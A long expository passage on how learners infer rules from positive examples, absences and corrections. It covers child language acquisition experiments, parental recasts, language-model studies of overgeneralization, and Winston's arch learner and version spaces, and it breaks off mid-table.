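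Sentences are not all equally likely, so the calculation differs slightly for language. Suppose a fifth of the uses of "donate" would follow the pattern "donated the museum a painting" if the verb allowed it. A child who had heard the verb twice would then have a 64% chance (0.8²) of not having heard the pattern, even if it were allowed. After 20 uses, the chance would be about 1%. But if only one use in a hundred would follow the pattern, the chance of missing it in 20 uses would be 82%, and the child would need to hear about 460 uses before it fell to 1%. The learner therefore needs some idea of how common the pattern would be if it were allowed. It must also consider kinds of sentence rather than individual sentences, because a child has never heard most correct sentences.

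### The same sentences presented in two ways

In *Differential Use of Implicit Negative Evidence in Generative and Discriminative Language Learning*, Hsu and Griffiths (2009) tested whether people adjust to the way examples are chosen. They taught 22 adults an invented language with three nouns, four verbs and three possible word orders. Everyone watched animated scenes with the same 96 sentences, of which 72 were grammatical and 24 were not. One verb appeared 18 times in a correct order and six times in an incorrect one, but never in the third. The main question was how people would interpret that missing combination.

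Half of the participants heard the grammatical sentences from an adult character who was always right, and the ungrammatical ones from a child character who was always wrong. The other half guessed whether each sentence was grammatical and then learned whether they were right. Participants who heard the two characters overwhelmingly rejected the missing combination, whereas most of those who guessed accepted it (*p* = 0.007).

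Two computer models had given the same pair of answers. One estimated how often each verb occurs in each word order from the correct sentences alone, and treated the word order that never occurred as ungrammatical. The other only learned to sort labelled sentences. It accepted the missing combination because the word order was correct in 27 of its 30 appearances with other verbs, and the verb was correct in 18 of its 24 appearances. So the guessers' answer was also reasonable. They seem to have treated the missing combination as uninformative and relied on the rest of the language.

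Treating absences as evidence also made participants more likely to reject orders that had occurred. One verb occurred nine times in each of two orders, but participants in the two-speaker group accepted these only 68% and 72% of the time, while the guessers accepted both every time. Another result shows that people can notice a gap without treating it as a prohibition. When the guessers had to describe scenes themselves, they used the missing combination in only 20% of their sentences with the verb in question, although most of them considered it grammatical.

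The child's errors didn't include the missing combination either. A learner who gave those errors full weight might have reasoned that the child would have produced the combination at some point if it were wrong. Participants in the two-speaker group said afterwards that they had ignored the child.

Hsu and Griffiths (2016), in *Sampling Assumptions Affect Use of Indirect Negative Evidence in Language Learning*, repeated the comparison in two modified experiments. In one, they gave 50 adults a language with a second verb that could take two orders, and told them that some verbs might do so, in case the first language had discouraged people from expecting it. In the other, they gave 80 adults a language in which the gap concerned contractions, like "it's" for "it is", instead of verbs. Both experiments produced the same difference between the groups. The evidence is weaker for learners who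 see no incorrect sentences. When Hsu and Griffiths removed the child's errors from the two-speaker condition, the difference pointed the same way but was only marginally significant. Because they have not tested children, they treat their conclusions about language acquisition as tentative.

### Why a case is missing

A series of experiments outside language isolates more cleanly how the reason for missing examples affects what people infer. Hayes, Banner and colleagues (2019), in *Selective sampling and inductive inference*, asked 100 students to imagine studying animals on an unexplored island. Each student saw 20 small birds, all of which had "plaxium blood". Some students learned that the expedition had only had time to sample small birds. The others learned that it had sampled only animals that tested positive for plaxium. The students then estimated how many other animals, from sparrows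 to lizards, would have plaxium blood.

The students whose expedition had looked only at small birds expected plaxium in a wider range of animals. The lack of lizards in that sample was no evidence about whether lizards have plaxium, because the sample could not have included any lizards. If the expedition had collected whatever tested positive, a lizard with plaxium could have turned up, so a sample of 20 small birds suggested that lizards don't have it.

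Some students also saw five other animals without plaxium. This explicit negative evidence sharply reduced the estimates of students in the small-birds-only condition. It had no clear effect on the others, who had apparently drawn much the same conclusion from the gap in the examples.

The second experiment, with 225 people online, used rocks on an invented planet and varied the sample size. The two explanations of the sampling made no clear difference after two small rocks, but they did after six, and the evidence of a difference was stronger after 12. The size principle predicts this, since a couple of small rocks could easily be a coincidence. Hayes and colleagues also expected people to discount the lack of large rocks when they knew that large rocks were rare on the planet. A third experiment, with 789 participants, gave no clear evidence that people did this, though after a fourth experiment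 the researchers count rarity among the factors that matter. People may be better at judging whether a case could have appeared than how often it should have.

### Entrenchment and pre-emption

Linguists who think children use indirect negative evidence disagree about which absences matter. Children sometimes say things like "Mom laughed the baby", on the model of "Dad boiled some water". They eventually stop, and there are two main proposals about which absence they have noticed.

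According to the entrenchment account, every use of "laugh" in another pattern counts against "laughed the baby". The more often a child hears sentences like "he laughed", "she's laughing at me" and "you made him laugh" without hearing "laughed the baby", the less acceptable that phrase seems. According to the pre-emption account, the important sentences are those that express the same meaning as "laughed the baby" in a different way. Someone who says "Mom made the baby laugh" could have said "Mom laughed the baby" but didn't. "He laughed at the dog" is not evidence of this kind, since nobody who wanted to say that would have considered "laughed the baby".

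Pre-emption counts only the occasions when the missing sentence had a real chance of occurring, whereas entrenchment counts every use of the verb, including many where the missing sentence could not have been used. The two are hard to separate in practice because the sentences that count towards pre-emption are a subset of those that count towards entrenchment, and verbs with a high count on one tend to have a high count on the other.

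*Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) reviews studies of people, which have given mixed results. In 2015 Ben Ambridge and colleagues found evidence for entrenchment but not for pre-emption. In 2018 they found that both effects were reliable but could rarely be told apart. In 2025 Samara and colleagues ran five studies with invented languages, which let the experimenter control everything the learner hears. All five supported pre-emption, but three found no effect of entrenchment.

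### Learning from failed expectations

A child can learn from absences without calculating probabilities. *Error and expectation in language learning* (Ramscar, Dye and McCauley, 2013) attributes this to prediction error, the difference between what a learner expects and what happens. The idea comes from research on animals. In 1968 the psychologist Robert Rescorla exposed two groups of rats to the same number of tones followed by electric shocks, but one group also heard tones without shocks. Those rats learned to fear the tone less. Since both groups had experienced equally many tones with shocks, the difference must have come from the shocks that did not arrive.

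The rule that Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972 describes this. Each cue has a strength *V* as a predictor of some outcome, and after each experience it changes by

Δ*V* = *αβ*(*λ* − Σ*V*)

where *α* and *β* set the speed of learning, Σ*V* is the combined strength of all the cues present, and *λ* is 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if it does not. Take a single cue with a strength of 0.5 and let *αβ* be 0.1. If the outcome occurs, the strength rises by 0.1 × (1 − 0.5), to 0.55. If it fails to occur, the strength falls by the same amount, to 0.45. A cue with no strength loses nothing, so an absence teaches the learner something only if the learner expected the outcome.

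Ramscar and colleagues apply the rule to children who say "mouses". A child who hears "mice" while looking at some mice could connect the word with several cues, such as the presence of mice, the presence of more than one thing, or both together. These cues always occur together, so the positive examples alone do not show which one matters. But when the child sees several rats and hears "rats", any expectation of "mice" based on seeing more than one thing proves wrong, and that connection weakens.

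Regular plurals also strengthen the connection between seeing several things and adding "-s", which leads children to say "mouses". In the researchers' simulation, this effect dominates early on. Later, the "-s" connection barely grows, while failed expectations continue to separate "mice" from the other plurals. This leads to the surprising prediction that practice with words like "rats" should make younger children say "mouses" more often and older children say it less often.

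The researchers tested this on 38 four-year-olds and 40 six-year-olds. The children named pictures of six regular and six irregular plurals for a Cookie Monster puppet, which encouraged them whatever they said. Some then did a memory task with pictures of regular plurals only, answering "yes" or "no" without naming anything, while the rest did a similar task with colours. Afterwards, all the children named the original pictures again. Among those who had seen the regular plurals, errors like "mouses" fell from an average of 2.25 out of six to 1.5 in six-year-olds, but rose from 2.54 to 3.27 in four-year-olds. The colour task made little difference at either age.

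The improvement in the older children is striking, because nobody corrected them or said "mice" to them during the experiment. The evidence for the rise among the younger children is weaker. The paper gives a *p*-value below 0.02, but the reported test statistic (*t* = 1.761 with 14 degrees of freedom) corresponds to about 0.10 on a two-sided test. A second way of scoring the answers did show a significant decline.

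The result fits earlier work from the researchers' group. In *Linguistic Self-Correction in the Absence of Feedback*, Ramscar and Yarlett (2007) found that children could improve at irregular plurals just by producing them repeatedly, even when they made errors. According to Ramscar and Dye's (2009) summary of those experiments in *Error and expectation in language learning*, older children moved towards the correct forms while younger ones got worse.

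These children already had the correct word in memory, so the experiments are good evidence about errors that Baker would call benign, like "mouses" and "goed". For errors that Baker would call embarrassing, like "donated the museum a painting", a child will learn from the pattern's absence only if something leads the child to expect the pattern.

### Language models trained on text alone

Researchers can remove sentences from a language model's training data to find out which ones mattered, which they cannot do with a child's upbringing. The model learns by predicting the next word in ordinary text. Nobody has to label anything in that text as ungrammatical, so a model that avoids "laughed the baby" must have learned to do so from positive examples.

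Guo and colleagues tested 14 language models, ranging from 124 million to 70 billion parameters, on 120 combinations of a verb and a sentence pattern. They measured how much higher a model's surprisal, which is greater for less probable text, was for the unusual version of a sentence than for the usual one. For one mid-sized model, this gap correlated strongly with people's preferences about 80 verbs (*r* = 0.79). To separate pre-emption from entrenchment, they compared 20 verbs that have one dominant alternative pattern with 20 equally frequent verbs that don't. The gap was 2.36 bits per word for verbs with a dominant alternative and 0.91 for the others, which favours pre-emption.

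They then further trained a small model on ten verbs. Tripling the frequency of the usual pattern widened the gap by 0.73 bits, while tripling that of the unusual one narrowed it by only 0.29 bits. They interpret this asymmetry as a sign that established patterns suppress competing ones, but acknowledge that it could also arise because the original training text already favoured the usual pattern.

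Wang, Shi and Misra (2026), in *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization*, object to the measure because the gap between two sentences can widen either when the bad sentence becomes less likely or when the good one becomes more likely. More training examples of "donated a painting to the museum" will make that sentence less surprising to a model, even if the probability of "donated the museum a painting" has not changed. The objection also weakens the comparison between the two sets of 20 verbs, since a verb with one dominant pattern is likely to be less surprising in that pattern.

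Their own experiment tests only the bad sentence. They trained small models from scratch on about 26 million words of transcribed conversation between children and their carers. For each of six verbs (go, laugh, cry, sleep, sneeze and smile), they made two versions of the transcripts. They removed every sentence of the type "you made me laugh" from one version, and the same number of other sentences with that verb from the other. If the models learned through pre-emption, those trained without "made me laugh" should have scored sentences like "Tommy laughed Mary" as more acceptable.

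Without sentences like "you made me laugh", the models generally rated errors like "laughed me" as less acceptable. Seeing "made me laugh" therefore seems to have acted as evidence for "laughed me". The training record supported this, because after a model met a sentence like "you made me laugh", its estimates for the good and the bad pattern tended to move in the same direction. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models learn that the two patterns go together from verbs like "boil", which allow both "made the water boil" and "boiled the water". Removing all 7,452 sentences of the "made me laugh" type, for every verb at once, had a weak effect in the direction that pre-emption predicts.

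Models trained on the full transcripts still preferred "made Mary laugh" to "laughed Mary", so they had learned the exception from positive text, without clearly relying on how each verb was used in the competing sentence. This is evidence that at least this kind of learner can learn exceptions without direct negative evidence, but it is much weaker evidence about how children learn them. The models had only the words, while a child can often see what the speaker is talking about and might notice that the speaker could have said "laughed the baby" but didn't. The study also covers only one type of error and one model design, and the paper notes that larger models or more data might give a different result.

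### When silence about an act is informative

A list of prohibitions can also leave things out. A guest who has been told not to eat the cake, the honey or the jam has heard nothing about the bread. Whether that means the bread is allowed depends on why those three foods came up.

Suppose 10 of the 100 foods in the kitchen are sweet, and the guest wonders whether the forbidden set is "everything sweet" or "everything". If a housemate had picked three forbidden foods at random as a warning, and all three were sweet, the size principle would apply to the forbidden set as it did to the snacks and favour "everything sweet" by 1,000 to 1. The guest could then stop worrying that nothing is allowed, even without being told of any food that is.

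But people usually forbid what someone has done or seems about to do. If the guest has a sweet tooth and has reached only for the cake, the honey and the jam, the housemates would have forbidden the same three things under either hypothesis. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the guest learns nothing about the bread from the prohibitions. The guest is like the expedition that looked only at small birds.

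Silence becomes informative when the guest does something and nobody objects. Suppose the guest thinks the bread is equally likely to be allowed or forbidden, and eats some in front of Ana and Ben at breakfast on five mornings. If the bread is forbidden, and there is, say, a 50% chance each morning that one of them would object, the chance of five silent mornings is 1 in 32. If the bread is allowed, silence is certain, assuming the housemates never object to something acceptable. After five silent mornings, the odds that the bread is allowed therefore rise from even to 32 to 1.

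The same calculation shows that silence provides little or no evidence when an objection is unlikely. If Ana and Ben are so polite that they would object only 5% of the time, five silent mornings raise the odds to just 1.3 to 1. The odds stay at 1 to 1 if the guest eats the bread alone at midnight and nobody notices, or if the guest never touches the bread, however many weeks go by.

A deliberate list of rules is different. If Ana goes through the cupboards on the first evening and points out everything guests should leave alone, her silence about the bread is good evidence that it is allowed, even though nobody has tried to eat it. But she will probably mention only things she can imagine a guest taking. She may not mention the antibiotics in the fridge door, because it would not occur to her that anyone might take them. In that case she is silent because she trusts the guest, and a guest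 who took her silence as permission would make a worse mistake than eating the cake.

A guest who watches the housemates eat sees a sample of what they actually do, so gaps in that sample can be informative in ways that gaps in a set of corrections are not. If nobody touches the cake in three days, the guest has some reason to leave it alone. The reason is stronger if the guest sees Ben look in the fridge for something sweet, leave the cake and settle for a dry biscuit. Ben's choice resembles the evidence in the pre-emption account, because he passed up the cake when he would have been expected to take it. But habits reflect taste as well as permission, and the housemates might never eat the lentils simply because they don't like them.

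A guest can therefore learn from the absence of prohibitions only by trying things where other people can see, and some of those attempts will be mistakes. A cautious guest who eats only rice avoids those mistakes but learns nothing from the housemates' silence about the bread.

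## Whether children are corrected, and whether correction works

The dispute over whether replies to their mistakes help children learn grammar involves three questions. Do parents respond differently to errors than to correct sentences? Do children notice the difference and change how they speak? Would they learn to speak correctly without it? An answer to one doesn't settle the others, since parents might correct every error while their children ignored the corrections, and a child might use corrections without needing them.

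### How "no negative evidence" became a premise

The psychologist B. F. Skinner argued in 1957 that parents teach children to talk by rewarding anything that vaguely resembles adult speech and then insisting on closer and closer approximations. Noam Chomsky replied two years later that he could find no support for this. In 1970 Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon examined whether mothers push their children towards correct grammar, either by approving of well-formed sentences and disapproving of ill-formed ones, or by misunderstanding the ill-formed ones more often. According to Demetras, Post and Snow (1986), in *Feedback to first language learners*, Brown and Hanlon found no sign of either.

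Mothers approved or disapproved of what the child meant and mostly ignored how the child said it. Morgan and colleagues quote an exchange in which a child says "Mama isn't boy, he a girl", and the adult replies "That's right."

This result came three years after Gold's theorem and seemed to show what the argument for innate grammar needed, that children learn from positive examples alone. Linguists such as C. L. Baker and Steven Pinker made "no negative evidence" a premise of theories in which children are born with detailed constraints on what a grammar can be. Morgan and colleagues, who are sympathetic to such theories, still call the evidence for the premise slim. That evidence consisted of Brown and Hanlon's study, a few anecdotes, and the fact that nobody had clearly shown that parents give negative evidence in some other way.

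Brown and Hanlon also looked at a narrow range of replies. One of their analyses counted only explicit approval and disapproval, and the other covered only replies to questions and to negative sentences. Demetras and colleagues point out that both analyses included only the mother's first reply, and so would have missed any correction that came a moment later.

### Differences in how parents reply

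In 1984 Kathy Hirsh-Pasek and colleagues repeated the study and again found that explicit approval did not depend on grammar. They also counted how often mothers repeated what a child had said, with or without changes. Mothers of two-year-olds repeated ill-formed sentences more often than well-formed ones, but mothers of three- and four-year-olds did not.

Demetras and colleagues recorded four mothers with their two-year-olds during play and meals. Only about 3% of the mothers' immediate replies were explicit corrections, and these followed grammatical sentences at least as often as ungrammatical ones. The mothers were correcting facts, as when a child said "orange juice" and his mother answered "No. That one's not orange."

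The less explicit replies did vary with grammar. All four mothers most often continued the conversation after a well-formed sentence, while three of them most often asked a question to clarify what the child meant after an ill-formed one. Demetras and colleagues suggest that a two-year-old could experience such a question as negative feedback without knowing any grammar, because it delays whatever the child was trying to achieve by speaking.

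A child may learn from a question of this kind that something went wrong, but may not be able to tell what. When a boy called Ben said "hat", his mother asked "She has a hat on?" She might have been unsure about the word, its role in the sentence or what Ben wanted. The researchers asked six adults to work out from a transcript which kind of error had prompted each reply. The adults could not do so reliably except for mispronunciations like "evelator", so a two-year-old probably can't either.

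By the end of the 1980s, several teams agreed that adults were more likely to expand or recast a young child's ungrammatical sentences than grammatical ones. In 1988, John Bohannon and Laura Stanowicz found that adults recast 15% of ill-formed sentences, and they thought such feedback might make many of the proposed innate constraints unnecessary.

### The calculation behind 85 repetitions

In *Negative evidence in language acquisition*, Marcus (1993) replied that nobody had explained how a child could use such feedback. He called it "noisy" because the same kinds of reply follow correct and incorrect sentences, but at different rates. By his calculation, a child would have to say the exact same sentence at least 85 times to be reasonably certain that it was ungrammatical.

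An example with illustrative figures shows how a number of that size can arise. Suppose a parent repeats 20% of a child's ungrammatical sentences and 12% of the grammatical ones. The child begins with no opinion about whether a certain sentence is grammatical, says it many times, and keeps count of the replies.

1. Each time the parent repeats the sentence, the odds that it is ungrammatical are multiplied by 0.20/0.12, or about 1.67.
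2. Each time the parent replies in some other way, the odds are multiplied by 0.80/0.88, or about 0.91.
3. If the sentence is ungrammatical, ten attempts will bring two repetitions and eight other replies on average. Together these multiply the odds by 1.67² × 0.91⁸, which is only about 1.3.
4. After 85 attempts, with 17 repetitions and 68 other replies, the odds reach 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. A child who wanted 99% would need about 177 attempts.

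The weakest assumption is that the child keeps a separate count for every sentence. A child rarely says the same sentence 85 times, but often makes the same type of error. Morgan and colleagues counted 2,077 missing articles, as in "see ball", in 58 hours of recordings of a boy called Adam. That is about 36 an hour, so if Adam had kept a single count of replies to all these errors, he would have reached 85 in under two and a half hours.

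Counting by type of error gives Adam plenty of feedback, but only if he already knows which of his sentences belong to the same type. "See ball" is missing an article, but "see water" is not. A child who grouped the two together would mix errors with correct sentences, making the difference in replies even fainter.

Marcus also suspected that the feedback was partly an artefact of how researchers classify replies. Adults nearly always speak grammatically, so when an adult repeats a child's exact words, those words were probably grammatical. This pattern would appear even if adults paid no attention to children's errors.

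An artefact can still be informative, as a much larger study shows. In *Of mouses and mans*, Waller, Nozari and Yurovsky (2022) collected 2,394 exchanges in which one of 223 children had used the plural of an irregular noun such as "mouse", "foot" or "child". The children were right 92% of the time. Parents repeated 34.1% of the correct plurals, but also 16.1% of errors like "mouses". Because errors are so rare, these repetitions gave the children very little information. By these figures, a repetition lowers the probability that the plural was wrong from 8% to about 4%, and the lack of one raises it to about 10%.

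Reformulations, in which the parent switched to a different form of the plural, were far more informative. Parents reformulated 27.3% of errors and never reformulated a correct plural. If every error has the same chance of a reformulation, a child who makes ten errors has a 96% chance of hearing at least one, and one is enough to show that the child's plural was wrong. The lack of reformulations after correct plurals is partly Marcus's artefact again, since an adult who always says "mice" can't reformulate a child who has said it too. But a child who assumes that adults know the right word can still infer from a reformulation that their own plural was wrong. To do so, the child has to notice the switch and take it as a correction, and a count of replies can't show whether that happens.

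Marcus's other objection was that no kind of noisy feedback reaches all children, at all ages, for all types of error. In the recordings that Morgan and colleagues studied, adults recast 26% of the faulty questions asked by a child called Eve, but only 8% of Adam's and 6% of Sarah's. Yet all three children's questions became more grammatical as the children got older. If every child learns to ask questions and some hear very few recasts, plentiful recasts can't be necessary, even if they help the children who hear them.

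### Putting the right form beside the wrong one

The calculation treats a reply only as a signal that occurs slightly more often after an error. But a parent who answers "mouses" with "Yes, those are mice!" also gives the child the correct word. Matthew Saxton based his 1997 "contrast theory" on this. A child who says "mouses" and immediately hears "mice" can notice that the adult used a different word for the same thing.

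Chouinard and Clark (2003) make a similar argument about ordinary conversation in *Adult reformulations of child errors as negative evidence*. Parents often check what a child means by repeating it in the conventional form. Because only the wording changes, the child can infer that the adult is offering a correction. The child can also see where the error is by comparing the two versions, which Ben couldn't do with a question about his hat.

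Chouinard and Clark analysed recordings of five children aged two to four, three learning English and two learning French. According to *Of Mouses and Mans* (Waller, Yurovsky and Nozari, 2024), adults reformulated almost half of the children's errors. They did this significantly more often than they repeated error-free sentences, and more often with younger children, who made more errors. The rates were similar for errors of pronunciation, word form, word choice and sentence structure, which is not what Marcus's last objection would suggest.

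The children seemed to be paying attention. They sometimes repeated the corrected word in their next turn, or began that turn with "yeah" or "uh-huh". They picked up new information the adult added, and they objected when the adult misunderstood them.

This is better evidence that children listen to reformulations than that they give up their errors. A child who says "yeah" may only be confirming that the adult has understood, and a child who objects to a misunderstanding is checking the meaning, as the mothers in Brown and Hanlon's study did. Even a child who repeats "mice" may say "mouses" again the next day.

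Saxton tested learning more directly, with invented verbs that had irregular past tenses, such as "pell", which became "pold". Some children heard the past tense and repeated it, while others had to attempt it before they heard the right form. The children who tried first learned the forms much better. In 1998, Saxton and colleagues found the same advantage over five weeks. Since both groups heard "pold", the positive example alone cannot explain the difference. Hearing it just after a failed attempt seems to have made it more useful.

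### Recasts and later grammar

Morgan and colleagues argue that a recast can work as a correction only if the child can tell it apart from other replies, takes it as a correction, and changes the right part of the grammar. To test whether children eventually drop the errors that adults recast, they tracked two errors over months or years in the recordings of Adam, Eve and Sarah. These were missing articles and missing or misplaced auxiliary verbs in questions like "Why you didn't put the top on?"

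Adults recast between 35% and 41% of missing articles, which should have made articles a favourable case for correction, but the recasts had no visible benefit in the short run. Adam included the article with his next noun 23% of the time after a recast, compared with 34% after the adult had moved on. For Eve the figures were 29% and 37%. When the researchers tested each of 79 recording sessions separately, they found a significant difference in four, about as many as chance would produce. Children did better after recasts in two of these sessions and worse in the other two.

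Effects might also build up slowly, so the researchers used a method that economists use to test whether interest rates predict employment. After removing each child's steady improvement with age, they tested whether the frequency of recasts helped predict how grammatical the child's speech would be over the following weeks, beyond what the child's earlier grammar predicted. For all three children, more recasts of missing articles predicted fewer correct articles in the following weeks, the opposite of what the correction theory requires. The analysis of questions, for which only Adam and Sarah had enough data, gave a similar result.

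Morgan and colleagues suggest that children hear a recast as another way of saying the same thing, and add it to what they already say. Children have reason to think so, because adults rephrase correct sentences too. A child who says "He turned the light on" may hear "Yes, he turned on the light", and both are correct. This would explain Jeffrey Farrar's 1992 findings. Children of 23 months were two to three times as likely to imitate a piece of grammar from a recast as the same piece from another kind of reply, but also three times as likely to repeat their original error.

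The finding does not establish that recasts do harm. Parents may recast more when a child is struggling with grammar, which can last for weeks. The analysis controls for this only as far as the child's earlier grammar reflects it. For Adam's questions, the final statistical model included no measure of his earlier grammar, so the apparent effect of recasts could be due to his earlier mistakes.

The study was also small. It followed three children, and in the article analysis the researchers kept any term with a *p*-value below 0.20, a lenient threshold chosen because the series were short. At the longest delays the relationship turned positive for Eve and Sarah, which could mean that corrections took a couple of months to have an effect or that the estimates were unstable. The study is fairly strong evidence against a large and prompt benefit, at least for these two errors.

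### Hearing the word before or after the mistake

The children in Saxton's study knew they were there to learn new words, but most children who say "mouses" are trying to talk about mice. Waller and colleagues therefore adapted Saxton's method to a game in which the plurals were incidental. Over video calls, 59 three- and four-year-olds helped an experimenter repair a "dream machine" by counting objects in pictures. In one group, the experimenter used the correct plural, such as "some snowmen", before the child counted the objects. In the other, the child counted first, and the experimenter then replied with the correct plural. Both groups heard each correct form the same number of times.

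At the start, the children got 65% of the irregular plurals wrong. By the end, those who heard the word before trying it themselves made reliably fewer errors, but those who heard it afterwards did not. The difference in improvement between the groups was not significant (*p* = 0.189), so the experiment can't show that hearing the word first is better. But it did not reproduce the large advantage that Saxton found for trying first.

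Counting may have taken up too much of the children's attention. In a second experiment, children only had to name pictures, and each child learned some words in one way and some in the other. They improved on both sets of words, but reformulations again gave no extra benefit. That experiment was unfinished in 2022, and Waller and colleagues published the completed research in 2024, with 56 children in one experiment and 99 in the other. It also found that making an error and then hearing the right form did not always help, and was never better than hearing the right form first.

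This may be because children also learn from what they say themselves. A child who says "mouses" practises the error, and Waller and colleagues suggest that a reformulation at best offsets that practice. This would also explain their finding that, in recorded conversations, children who had just heard a reformulation were about twice as likely to repeat their error as to adopt the correct word.

The results are compatible with Saxton's if correction helps most when the learner recognizes it as correction. Children learning "pold" had been told they were learning new words and had no habit to overcome. Children in ordinary conversation already have habits, are thinking about something else, and get corrections that look like friendly agreement.

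Children's poor uptake of recasts is unlikely to come from an inability to understand "not". De Carvalho and Dautriche reported in 2025 that 20-month-olds can use negative statements to learn what words mean. A statement that something is *not* called by a certain name is explicit, unlike a recast.

### Whether children need corrections

Recasts are a small part of what children hear. Morgan and colleagues estimate that recasts contained about 5% of the articles adults used and about 3% of the relevant questions. If a child silently compares what an adult says with what the child would have said, they can do so with any sentence, whether or not it responds to a mistake. This is close to the learning from failed expectations that Ramscar and colleagues describe.

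MacWhinney describes several other processes that could help children avoid errors or recover from them. Children may be slow to extend a pattern to words they haven't heard it used with, correct forms may compete with incorrect ones, and children may monitor their own speech. If one of these processes failed for a particular error, the others could make up for it. Corrections would also help, but no child would depend on them entirely.

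MacWhinney also reports that from about 1980 the argument for innate grammar relied less on the lack of corrections and more on the lack of positive examples. Chomsky's best-known case is how children turn sentences like "The man who is running is coming" into questions. They ask "Is the man who is running coming?" and never "Is the man who running is coming?", although Chomsky thought a person might go through much of life without hearing a relevant example. MacWhinney searched about 3 million sentences of speech to children and found only one question of this kind. But he found hundreds like "Where is the dog that you like?", which he argues teach children the same thing, that the verb at the front belongs to the main clause. If he is right, children learn from ordinary speech to avoid some errors before anyone could correct them.

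Corrections also do little to shorten the search for the right grammar, because they come after a mistake. Assumptions about what a grammar could be like do shorten it, as Morgan and colleagues illustrate with two mathematical models of the same kind of learner. The model published in 1973 made the equivalent of three assumptions, and guaranteed success only if the learner might hear sentences with up to 400,000 clauses nested inside one another. The 1980 model made slightly more than 20 assumptions and needed no more than two levels of nesting. Anyone explaining how children learn from short sentences, with few errors, therefore still has to identify what limits their guesses, though the limits need not be specific to language.

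### Corrections that supply an alternative

In all these reformulation experiments, the children heard the correct form. Saxton's children heard "pold" and Waller's heard "snowmen", and the researchers varied only whether the children heard it before or after their own attempt. So even the results most favourable to correction do not show that a child could learn irregular words from "no" alone. A parent who said only "not mouses" would leave the child to guess among "mices", "meese" and other forms.

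The most useful correction children get in ordinary conversation therefore contains a positive example. A housemate who sees the hungry guest reaching for Ben's eggs in the kitchen would give the same kind of correction by saying "those are taken, but there's plenty of rice".

The housemate can offer this only if they know what the guest is trying to do. Parents can reformulate "mouses" as "mice" because the child's meaning is obvious and English has one usual word for it. If the guest wanted the eggs for baking, rice won't help. A child who learns "mice" also has the whole answer for that word, but the kitchen may hold a dozen acceptable dinners, and a guest who is told about the rice still doesn't know whether the bread is allowed.

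Instead of asking a guest not to eat the eggs and offering rice, a tactful housemate might just say "there's rice, if you're hungry". The guest could easily take this as hospitality and eat both, because it takes an explicit "no" to rule out the eggs. Children may make the same mistake when an adult recasts their sentence in the correct form and they treat the recast as one more way of saying the same thing.

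Parents seldom tell children explicitly that their grammar is wrong, but they comment more readily on behaviour. Demetras and colleagues excluded remarks about behaviour, most often "good", from their count of explicit feedback on speech. Almost all the remaining feedback concerned the truth of what the child had said. The one exception was a mother who approved of her child for saying "please".

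## Near misses and other contrasting examples

Around 1970 Patrick Winston, then a doctoral student at MIT, wrote a program that learned what an arch is from a handful of scenes built out of toy blocks. The program, described in his thesis *Learning structural descriptions from examples*, learned something definite from every scene, unlike programs that adjust numerical weights a little after each of many examples. Some of the most useful scenes showed structures that were almost arches. Winston called these near misses, meaning negative examples that differ from a positive one in a single relevant respect.

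### Winston's arch learner

The program turns each scene into a network, in which the nodes stand for blocks and the links for relations between them. It can recognise some relations, such as support and contact, from the start. The teacher first shows it an arch made of two upright blocks with a third lying across the top. The program stores the network as its model of an arch, but it can't yet determine which links matter. Winston went through the next steps in a 2010 lecture.

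1. The teacher takes the top block off, lays it on the ground and tells the program that this is not an arch. The only difference from the model is that the uprights no longer support anything, so the program changes "supports" to "must support".
2. The teacher puts the top block back, pushes the uprights together and says that this isn't an arch either. The only difference now is a new link between the uprights, "touches", so the program adds "must not touch" to its model.
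3. The teacher shows an arch whose top block is red instead of white. Since this is still an arch, the program records that the top can be either colour. If it later sees a blue one, and knows that there are no other colours, it stops caring about colour.
4. The teacher shows an arch with a wedge on top. The program looks for a small category that covers both bricks and wedges, and requires only that the top belong to it.

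In the version of the program that Minsky and Papert (1971) describe in *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence*, the smallest category in memory that covered both shapes was "prism", so the program defined an arch as a prism resting on two upright blocks that do not touch. If the teacher had then put a pyramid on top and called that an arch too, the program would have had to widen "prism" to "object".

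The program widened its model after every positive example and narrowed it after every near miss. It needed both kinds of example. For instance, every arch it saw had a gap between the uprights, which fits "the uprights may touch" just as well as "the uprights must not touch", so only a near miss could show which was correct.

### Why most negative examples teach little

If the teacher had pointed to a single red pyramid and said "not an arch", the program would have learned almost nothing. A pyramid differs from the model in its shape, its colour, the number of blocks and the lack of any support, and any of these could be the reason it is not an arch. *A Survey of Induction Algorithms for Machine Learning* (Porter, 1983) adds that even when the program knows which relation is at fault, there may be several ways to tighten it. Winston avoided both problems by allowing only near misses as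 negative examples.

A near miss is also useful only if the program already has a positive example to compare it with. If the teacher had started with the touching uprights and said only "not an arch", the program would have had no reason to single out the contact between them. The program's first example is therefore always positive.

*Extending Analogical Generalization with Near-Misses* (2015) notes that early programs of this kind needed a teacher to pick the examples by hand, and the teacher had to understand how the program represented things internally. The paper's program, ALIGN, searches its memory for near misses instead, but it still needs labelled examples of both kinds to search through.

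### Version spaces

Winston's program kept one model at a time, so when an example allowed more than one change, it had to choose one and go back if the choice turned out badly. In *Version Spaces*, Mitchell (1977) proposed keeping every hypothesis that fits the examples so far. There are usually too many to list, so the learner stores only the narrowest and broadest ones, and every hypothesis between them is still possible.

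A positive example widens the narrowest hypothesis, as it does for Mitchell's cautious learner, and eliminates any broad hypothesis that leaves it out. A negative example narrows the broadest hypotheses just enough to exclude it, and eliminates any narrow hypothesis that includes it. When the narrowest and broadest hypotheses become the same, the learner has found the concept.

Researchers in Edinburgh later rebuilt the arch learner along these lines. Bundy (1981), in *The Winston-Plotkin-Young-Linz Learning Program*, explains that the new version can detect when it cannot classify a structure. It classifies a structure inside the lower boundary as an arch and one outside the upper boundary as a near miss. It needs the teacher's answer for structures in the "grey area" between the two.

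The example of Aldo and his water sport shows the method at work. Four days are enough to bring the 973 hypotheses down to six:

| Day | Enjoyed? | Narrowest hypothesis | Broadest hypotheses | Number left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sunny, warm, normal humidity, strong wind, warm water, steady forecast | Yes | Only days exactly like this | Any day | 64 |
| 2. The same, but with high humidity | Yes | Sunny, warm, strong wind, warm water, steady forecast | Any day | 32 |
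| 3. Rainy, cold, high humidity, strong wind, warm water, changing forecast | No | No change | Any sunny day; any warm day; any day with a steady forecast | 28 |
| 4. Sunny, warm, high humidity, strong wind, cool water, changing forecast | Yes | Sunny, warm, strong wind | Any sunny day; any warm day | 6 |

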